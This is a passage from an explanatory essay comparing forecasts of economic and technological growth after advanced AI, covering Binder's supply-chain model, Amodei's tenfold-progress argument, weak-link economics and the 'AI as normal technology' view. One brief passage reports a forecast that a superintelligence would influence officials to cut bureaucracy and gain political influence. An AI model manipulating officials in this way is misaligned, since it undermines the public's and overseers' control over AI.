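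### Binder's model of the whole supply chain

A robot needs motors, a motor needs copper, a copper smelter needs electricity, and a power station needs steel and concrete. Binder uses input-output tables to estimate how fast all of this can grow together. In these tables, the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

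The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest growth rate that such an economy can sustain. In a slightly simplified form, his condition is:

x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx

- x is a list of what each industry produces in a year.
- A is a table of what industries use up. One entry gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars.
- K is a table of what industries have to own. One entry gives the dollars of machine tools that a carmaker needs in order to produce a dollar of cars a year.
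- δ is the share of this capital that wears out each year.
- g is the growth rate.

The left side is everything the economy makes. On the right, Ax is what industries use up in production, δKx replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is new capital. Nothing is left over for people to consume. Only one mix of industries lets every part of the economy grow together at the highest possible rate, and a computer can find both the mix and the rate. The main difference in Binder's full model is that each kind of asset wears out at its own rate.

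An economy with a single industry shows how the equation works. The tables A and K become single numbers, a and k, and the equation rearranges to:

g = (1 − a − δk) / k

Suppose that each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials (a = 0.5) and requires 60 cents of capital (k = 0.6), and that 8% of the capital wears out each year (δ = 0.08). These numbers are only illustrative. They give:

g = (1 − 0.5 − 0.048) / 0.6 ≈ 0.75

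If the owners add new capital once a year, output grows by 75% a year and doubles in about 15 months. In Binder's model, they add it continuously, so the doubling time is 0.693/g, where g is the annual growth rate, or about 11 months. If each dollar of output required twice as much capital, the doubling time would rise to about 25 months.

Wages don't appear in the equation because robots and computers replace workers and count as more things for the economy to build. For the same reason, a robot's payback time is a poor guide to how fast the economy can double. Binder thinks a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but the factories, machines and power stations around it would take much longer to reproduce.

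### What slows the economy down

Binder gives the details in a 2026 series of articles, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds another cost to those above it. "Round the clock" means working 24 hours a day with normal stops for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency. The last column allows no stops.

| What the calculation includes | Today's hours | Round the clock | No stops |
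|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output going to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Robots and computers make little difference to the doubling time at the prices Binder expects. A $425,000 share of a data centre would replace more than 100 workers if doing their work took about as much computing as their brains do. But the highest estimates of how much computing a brain does are 10,000 times the lowest. Binder says in his shorter article that robots and chips ten times as expensive wouldn't slow growth significantly, but the series suggests that, with round-the-clock working, they would raise the doubling time from about 11 months to 18.

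Copper ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. As the economy grows, each tonne of copper might need two or three times as much mining equipment as it does now. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this would barely change the growth rate.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the reserves. If the economy ran on electricity from nuclear plants or from solar panels with batteries, it would take 17 or 18 months to double instead of 11, before counting construction delays and consumption. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. Even that may be too fast, because his solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* who objected that four hours was far too little for a reliable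 supply.

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because materials in an unfinished building can't produce anything. On average, materials wait about half the construction time, since some arrive only near the end. Binder expects robot crews to finish buildings in three to six months, faster than most factories are built today. If materials waited a year on average, his round-the-clock economy would take 14 months to double instead of 11, and a two-year wait would make it 17 months. Both figures leave out consumption.

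Consumption slows growth more than any of these. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Davidson pointed out that his own estimate assumes owners reinvest everything. If they kept reinvesting only about 20%, as they do today, doublings would take five times as long, so a yearly doubling would become a five-year doubling, or growth of about 15% a year.

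Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high, much as Scott Alexander expects fear of rivals to make governments move faster. At a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvested everything would, after two years, produce more than twice as much as an initially equal rival that reinvested half. This comparison doesn't measure how much consumption citizens of the country that reinvested everything would give up.

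As a check, Binder ran a simpler version of the model, with free labour, on 18 rich countries. Excluding Ireland and Britain, whose data had problems, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, ranging from about one year in France to 1.8 in Germany. The result therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the American economy. But all the estimates are limited by the capital data, which governments publish only in broad groups. Even the detailed American model, which has 398 industries, takes most of its capital data from about 70.

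### Better methods from old factories

Today's factories suit an economy in which workers are expensive and growth is slow. Binder estimates that robots and AI could do the same work for about 8% of what people cost. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he asks how much faster the economy could grow if its owners switched to the existing methods best suited to these new conditions. His central estimate is that it would double every four to eight months.

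Companies without human staff would save on offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs in vehicles. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if output doubles every year, because after 30 years the economy will be about a billion times larger and it will hardly matter whether the machine still works.

Binder also found that the American economy of 1947 had more than twice the maximum growth rate of today's. Its factories used more workers and less machinery, and companies have since added equipment to save labour. With cheap robots, the older methods would make sense again. For example, he suggests that a steel mill with fifty workers and less equipment could be a better choice than one with five workers and more equipment. One strength of this evidence is that the older methods worked at full scale. However, only 97 industries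 were similar enough to compare across the decades, and the comparison is less reliable for complicated goods such as machinery.

The faster the economy could grow, the more it loses by waiting. Binder shows this with another one-industry model:

g = r × e^(−gτ)

Here r is the growth rate without delays, τ is the delay in years, and e is about 2.718. If r is 0.75, a two-year delay raises the doubling time from 11 months to 23. If better methods then doubled r to 1.5, the doubling time would fall to less than six months without delays, but only from 23 months to 16 with the two-year delay. Cheaper machines therefore help much less unless owners can also put them to work sooner. Binder's estimates assume nobody spends time on permits and all construction is as fast as the fastest examples today.

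An engineer who commented on the series suggested shrinking the machines. Many processes run about five times faster when everything is a fifth of its normal size, and the engineer estimated that such an economy could double in five weeks. It would use most of its capacity to build more small machines and a small part to build full-sized goods. The engineer admits that processes that depend on heat, such as those that use ovens, don't shrink as well. Nobody has built even a small part of such an economy.

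### Starting from almost nothing

These doubling times apply to an economy that already consists mostly of robots and heavy industry. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output and primary metals nearly 7%. In the United States today, they make up about 1% and 0.6%. The autonomous sector, which runs and reproduces itself without human labour, hardly exists.

A small sector can grow very fast for years before it noticeably affects the whole economy, as in the construction boom imagined earlier. A sector that begins at 1% of the economy and doubles every year needs more than six years to match the size of the rest.

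In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first supposes that investors put a fixed share of GDP into the autonomous sector each year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size. Total output then doubles after T years:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

Here g is the sector's own growth rate, v is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and s is the share of GDP invested in the sector. About 13% of American GDP now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went into the autonomous sector, total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of GDP did, it would take about twelve years. That is 130 times less investment, but a sector that doubles every year grows 130-fold in about seven years.

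He then models 71 industries separately. An imaginary planner decides what to build each year to maximize growth while keeping everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months, since the country makes so little of either. Electricity and other utilities take much longer to double, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder considers utilities the best single measure of the economy's size.

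| Conditions | Utilities double after | Utilities quadruple after |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hours, no construction delays | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Round the clock, no delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Round the clock, half-year delays, up to 50% of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Round the clock, one-year delays, up to 30% invested | 6.7 years | over 10 years |

The table counts time from when machines can replace human labour throughout the economy, which could be well after AGI first exists. The first two rows also require a huge amount of investment. With round-the-clock working and no growth in consumption, investment passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. The United States now invests about 18%, so the last two rows are more believable.

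Binder therefore expects the early years to look like an enormous investment boom. Companies would compete for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might even hire more people. With round-the-clock work, the number of robots would reach about 20 million in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, because people are using most of them and a house contains little that a factory needs.

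His result is also hard to reconcile with the tenfold gain from directing human workers. He finds that energy production can't double within the first two years, even if robots do all the work and every available dollar goes into growth. Better-managed human workers probably wouldn't achieve more, so physical output could rise tenfold quickly only if each unit took much less energy to produce.

The model assumes a planner who knows from the first day that machines can do every job and never builds the wrong factory, so its economy grows faster than any real one would. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity and agree on what to build. Binder acknowledges that this could slow things down, but points out that companies will probably have built many robots and factories before full automation arrives, which would shorten the delay.

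### How quickly a power system could pay for itself

Energy also limits how fast the economy can grow. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. An economy that relies on that source can't grow at a continuous rate above one divided by the payback time in years, so its doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time.

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar cited a review that put the payback time of solar panels at one to four years, and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. But with continuous growth, panels with a one-year payback time would allow a doubling in about eight months, and panels with a four-year payback time would allow one in almost three years. Batteries and power lines would lengthen these times.

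Binder also tried to work out how much lower the limit could go with known physics and decades of engineering advances. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubled every few weeks could use panels that lasted only one year. His design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, with light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Machines would roll the film out over the ground and staple it down. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, would provide power at night, and cables would carry electricity up to 1,000 kilometres.

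This system would generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. The smelters and factories that make it also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy can't spread that energy over decades of use. Including it gives a shortest possible doubling time of 13 days, or 16 once he allows for the time it takes to build the factories and make the materials. When he varies the design and the transport delays, the limit stays between about ten days and a month.

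Several parts of the design don't yet work as it requires. No company makes these perovskite cells at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but it has run for only hundreds of hours in tests. The cells also need iodine and caesium, and known reserves would run out once the cells supplied about five times the world's present power use. Engineers might solve all these problems, especially with a superintelligence's help, but the argument would then no longer rest only on machines that exist now.

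Binder finds that, with existing technology and round-the-clock working, free energy would cut the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. He thinks robots and computer chips could be harder to speed up than energy, because they depend on longer supply chains.

### Possible growth and likely growth

Vasco Grilo shared a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible, but that readers can infer "very little about its likelihood" from it.

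Binder calls his estimate conservative because it assumes technology doesn't improve. But von Neumann's method finds the fastest growth that a given technology allows. A real economy would grow that fast only if people invested nearly everything in the right industries and governments let them build. A superintelligence could raise this maximum by inventing better machines, but better machines wouldn't necessarily give anyone a reason to build as fast as possible.

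Binder does give some reasons to think such growth is likely. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring one, and that if one country refused to build them, a rival would soon have a far larger industry. He treats slow diffusion as a delay of a few years. He also expects regulation to slow the build-out, though he doesn't estimate by how much, and thinks stopping it entirely would be very hard. Finally, he argues that economists who predict slow growth must be predicting that full automation won't happen. This last claim goes too far, because someone can expect full automation and still expect slower growth. People might consume most of the output or restrict how much land and energy the factories use.

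It is also unclear who would want so much output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. After that, growth would need other buyers. Another reader suggested governments in an arms race, or people who want to remake the world to suit their ideology or religion. Such demand could keep factories growing for a long time, but it isn't certain to appear.

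Computer chips are a more immediate worry. One reader thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long construction times by building more chip factories at once. He admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that the broad industry categories in his data could be hiding the problem. A shortage of a product can hold up everything that depends on it, even if the product is a small part of spending. The most advanced chips need extremely complex machines to print their circuits, and industry spending data can't show how quickly more of those machines could be built.

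## The view that a century of progress fits into about a decade

People who hold the middle position expect shortages and delays like these even after AI surpasses human experts. They think powerful AI would speed up progress about tenfold but doubt it could do much more at first, because some steps would stay slow however capable the AI was.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this view in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He counts from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to do any work a person can do remotely. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* keeps this definition, which falls slightly short of ASI. He expects such AI to give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years of progress in five to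 ten years. By then, he thinks, doctors could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan to about 150. He admits that nobody could confirm the longer lifespan so soon.

### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei argues that a superintelligence would not solve every problem within days, because even geniuses have to wait for experiments and for someone to build the hardware. He also disagrees that society and a lack of data already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add little. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct human teams.

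To find a middle course, he asks what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He lists five limits:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
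- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back technology that works, as happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Intelligence can get around most of these limits in time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animal experiments, or build a larger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow progress a lot at first and less later. Similarly, he thinks AI will probably improve AI, but that the other limits will reduce how much this speeds up the rest of science.

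A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei makes that claim only about physical laws. The two disagree about how long it would take to find ways around the bottlenecks, and neither has a measurement.

### Why ten times faster in biology

Amodei's figure for biology depends on a small number of discoveries. He estimates that about one major tool or technique a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. The discoveries also often come years after they become possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize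 they could use it to edit genes. And most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

This argument may look stronger than it is, because overdue discoveries are easy to spot only after someone has made them. The tenfold figure also assumes that the rest of biology speeds up as much. If half of all progress came ten times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take nine years, which is still within Amodei's range, but a century of progress would take 18.

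He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. Both would require progress at least 100 times as fast as usual, so his doubt is about the early delay rather than the average speed. The delay arises because every project needs several slow rounds of experiments, even if thousands of projects run side by side. On this view, the first year would produce few finished results and later years would produce many.

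Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. If a very effective drug took about a year from start to finish, researchers could make several attempts in a decade. Drugs against ageing are harder to test because their full effects take decades to appear. He hopes for early biological signs that could stand in for those effects.

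He is less confident about economies. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year. In ten years, that would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to roughly China's present level, if the population stayed the same.

### From more researchers to more technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole and show their arithmetic. To illustrate the pace, they imagine everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 arriving ten times as fast. Astronauts would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba.

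The argument starts from growth in research effort. The number of human researchers grows about 4% a year. Computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before, so the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI does as much research as people do. Even so, total research effort rises about ten-million-fold in the following decade.

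More researchers don't produce proportionally more progress, because they duplicate one another's work and because new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation for this:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for duplicated work. The power of 2.4, which comes from American data since 1930, reflects how progress gets harder as technology advances.

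For progress to become ten times as fast immediately, the world would need about 21.5 times as many researchers (10^(1/0.75)). To keep up that pace as ideas got harder to find, their number would then have to grow 40% a year instead of 4%, which adds another factor of 29 over the decade. Together, these make about a 620-fold increase. The increase in the conservative scenario is far larger, enough for about 300 years of progress in ten.

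The equation models research as thought alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for laboratories and slow experiments by requiring ten times as much effort, and they argue that AI would design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also average progress across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine made no progress and hospitals looked much as they do now. That makes their forecast easier to fulfil than Amodei's.

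The tenfold allowance is a guess, and a footnote shows how much depends on it. If each doubling of research effort adds only a fixed amount to the pace, as it might when most projects are waiting for experiments, then ten million times the effort raises technological progress from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is then no longer clear. Their case is weaker than the 19.6% suggests, because progress would reach that pace only at the end of the decade. The average would be about 10.6%, enough for 70 years of progress in ten, and the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

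### Weak links

Economists who study growth often doubt that extra thought can make up for missing experiments, or that any abundant input can make up for a scarce one. Charles Jones of Stanford University calls the scarce inputs weak links. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which one. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his observation that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but economic growth did not speed up over that period.

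A formula with two inputs shows the effect:

Y = 1 / (0.1/h + 0.9/m)

Y is output, h is the amount of work that only people can do, and m is the amount of automated work. All three start at 1. If machines do ten times as much work while h stays at 1, output rises to 5.3. If they do 100 times as much, it rises to 9.2. Output can never exceed ten times h, however large m becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, with amounts of work in place of time.

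But h can rise above 1. Suppose a tenth of the workforce originally did the human-only work. Once machines take over everything else, the other nine-tenths can move into that work, so h rises to 10 and the ceiling on output rises from 10 to 100. Amodei expects something similar within individual jobs. If AI does 90% of a job, he expects the remaining 10% to expand until it employs almost everyone.

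The height of the ceiling also depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, production follows a fixed recipe, and extra flour is useless without extra eggs. The formula above has σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 or more, there is no ceiling. If people must do a share u of all tasks and can move freely between them, the ceiling is:

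(1/u)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of original output.

| Elasticity of substitution | One task in ten needs people, workers stay put | One task in ten, workers move | One task in twenty, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 400 |

Binder's reply to the weak-link argument uses the top figure in the last column, 20-fold growth, so he is using the least favourable elasticity. At one doubling a year, output would take a little over four years to grow 20-fold, and he expects engineers to automate most of the remaining tasks by then. Retraining people for the remaining jobs could be the harder part, since by assumption even a superintelligence with robots couldn't do those jobs.

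Binder also points out that other production doesn't depend on some kinds of human work. If parents insist on human babysitters, babysitting will become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but this won't hold up steel production. Such work would slow GDP growth much more than it would slow growth in physical output.

### What weak links imply for growth

Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links mattered in the past and project the results forward. They set σ at 0.3. In one calculation, output rises by only 18% even when AI does an unlimited amount of all the thinking work that people could do from home, which they take to be a third of GDP.

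That figure assumes that the displaced workers, half the workforce on Jones and Tonetti's numbers, stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were equally good at them, the same equation would give a rise of nearly 50%, even with no new machines. That is still a small gain from unlimited free thinking, so the middle position also needs robots or new inventions.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating.

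Their historical data are shaky. They asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and judge how far companies had automated them each year, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The starting point matters more for forecasts of what follows ASI. Both simulations begin with today's economy and automate it at historical rates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does. But Jones agrees that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, and in his model with Tonetti it explodes once they have taken over all of them.

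### The case for growth above 30% a year

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for such an explosion. For most of history, more output fed more people, who produced more output and more ideas. That loop broke when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI workers would restore it, because companies could spend their income on making more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that growth at about ten times today's rate was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

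The research group Epoch AI has since built models of the same loop. According to 80,000 Hours, adding general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 each to a standard growth model makes output grow 30% a year, even if the robots don't invent anything.

A rough calculation shows how a cheap robot could have this effect. Suppose a worker with $400,000 of buildings and equipment produces $160,000 a year. Many standard growth models set σ at 1, which lets a company produce a fair amount with much less equipment per worker. If robots cost $10,000 each, a company does best to give each one about $6,700 of equipment. Each robot then produces about $31,000 a year, nearly twice the combined cost of the robot and its equipment. If owners invest 20% of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows about 32% a year.

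If each robot needed the full $400,000 of equipment, the same economy would grow less than 3% a year. The two cases differ only in the elasticity, with the robot's price and abilities unchanged. A weak-link economist could fairly object that a robot with $6,700 of equipment can't run a chip factory. But the slow result also depends on investing only 20% of output. Binder's yearly doubling likewise assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, but that nearly all output is reinvested.

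### How fast human-only work would have to shrink

Growth can explode even when each task depends heavily on the others, if automation keeps advancing. This happens in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where companies collect data as they produce and use it to improve their existing machines and automate more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the ceiling formula to AI research and finds that if the share of tasks that need people shrinks too slowly, those tasks eventually limit how fast research advances.

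Most of the dispute therefore depends on how fast that share is assumed to shrink. As a rough guide, the formula implies that with σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, the ceiling on output rises 30% a year if the human-only share of tasks falls about 17% a year. For output to keep doubling every year, the share would have to fall about 38% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it fell from 28% of tasks in American business in 2000 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year. In their simulation of an economy that automates like the computer industry, it initially falls about 4% a year.

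Growth of 30% would thus require automation to advance about ten times as fast as it has this century, taking the human-only share from 19% to about 3% in a decade. An ASI could do all the thinking in that 19% from the start, so automating the rest would depend mainly on robots and on what people allowed them to do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. A good enough robot could do the rewiring. Parents may want a human teacher however good robots become, but keeping kindergarten teaching human, like keeping babysitting human, wouldn't slow factory production.

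## The view that change takes several decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still change almost everything. Even a robot that could rewire a building would have to satisfy customers, insurers and building inspectors, and they argue that hurdles like these will set the pace.

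### A speed limit at every stage

In their terms, invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product. Diffusion may also require new habits, company structures or laws. AI helps or harms people only when somebody deploys it, so faster invention has little effect on its own. Narayanan listed the main obstacles in slides for a World Bank conference.

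| Stage | Example | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editor | A product has to work far more reliably than a demonstration |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning takes time, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

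Developers also learn from how people use their products, so slow adoption holds back innovation. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars, however, have taken more than two decades, because developers needed data from real roads and safety limited how many cars they could put on them at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow feedback in many industries. Much of what a company's employees know is not written down, so AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each company. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies restrict.

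They think much of this caution is justified. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

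Outside such sensitive areas, many people try AI but few use it much. In a survey they cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. This use raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it. At that rate, using AI in every working hour would raise output by only about 25%, so a much larger effect would require better AI as well as wider use.

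Citadel Securities, a trading firm, similarly argues that AI may speed up its own development without speeding up its adoption in the same way, according to Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026).

### Electric motors in American factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electrification, which they take from the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, according to Buteau's summary of David's research, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Factories took about 40 years to get halfway to full electrification. The Dispatch gives similar dates, saying that electricity overtook steam around 1920 and that the change was complete by the 1940s. Productivity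 growth rose by about five percentage points in the decade after 1919.

Factory owners were slow to switch to electricity partly because the large gains depended on reorganising the factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners therefore crowded machines around the shafts, often on several floors. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then lay out the whole factory in the order of the work. They also had to reorganise jobs, give workers more freedom, and change how they hired and trained people. Companies worked out these changes by experimenting, industry by industry.

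An ASI could shorten part of this delay, since it could probably work out the best layout for a new kind of factory in far less than 40 years. It would have less effect on the owners' other reason for waiting, which was that their old buildings still worked. Slow economic growth contributed to the 40-year lag, because an owner whose market grows 2% a year loses little by using an old factory until it wears out. If output could double every year, waiting would cost far more, so the owner would replace the factory sooner.

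Later technologies may also spread faster. An article in the IMF (2025) magazine *Finance & Development* calls computing's productivity gains unprecedented in speed and size compared with steam's early effects, and concludes that society has become better at using new technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor are not convinced that diffusion is speeding up. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, while personal computers reached 20% within three, but computers were expensive and trying a chatbot costs almost nothing.

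### If superintelligence is possible after all

Narayanan and Kapoor partly reject the question of what happens after superintelligence, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that intelligence doesn't fit on a single scale, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, people became powerful through their tools, and AI will be one of those tools, so AI should be compared with people who use AI. They expect AI to outperform those people easily in only a few tasks, such as chess, where computing speed is decisive.

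They offer two predictions as tests of their view. They say AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first prediction has narrowly held so far. In December, Ben Wilson reported for the forecasting site Metaculus that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems had finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

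Their argument about speed does not depend on those predictions. They say that even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast, innovation and diffusion would still happen at human speed. If ASI is possible, this implies that mathematics and software might advance quickly while hospitals, courts and most companies take decades to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI can't fully replace medical researchers unless people let it run large experiments on patients.

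Some steps happen at "human speed" because people need time to learn or build trust. Others take time because people choose to stay in charge, a choice that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend as well as predict. A forecast of several decades therefore depends partly on people taking their advice. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and that they would then probably be completely wrong.

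### Why adoption might be faster this time

In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) argues that the boldest adopters will determine how fast change happens. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be accurate, since the second covers a much narrower use, but neither shows how much patients' treatment changed.

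The AI Futures Project's argument requires only three groups to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own products. The project expects that once one of them has a superintelligence, it will help with other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut bureaucracy. The project concedes that factories and robots face more barriers. Its reply is therefore a better explanation of how AI could quickly gain ability and political influence than of how fast the physical world would change.

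Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. In their guide, they point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. They also expect market forces to discourage companies from giving AI too much freedom, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

The two sides draw different lessons from self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project notes that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and concludes that the cars took decades because today's AI learns inefficiently, which better AI could fix. But proving that a driver is safe takes much longer than learning to drive. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence,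 that it did no worse. At 150 miles a day each, a hundred cars would need 46 years and ten thousand cars less than six months. The time needed therefore depends mainly on how many cars the authorities allow before they have proof. They would still make that decision, though an ASI might persuade them with simulations or other evidence.

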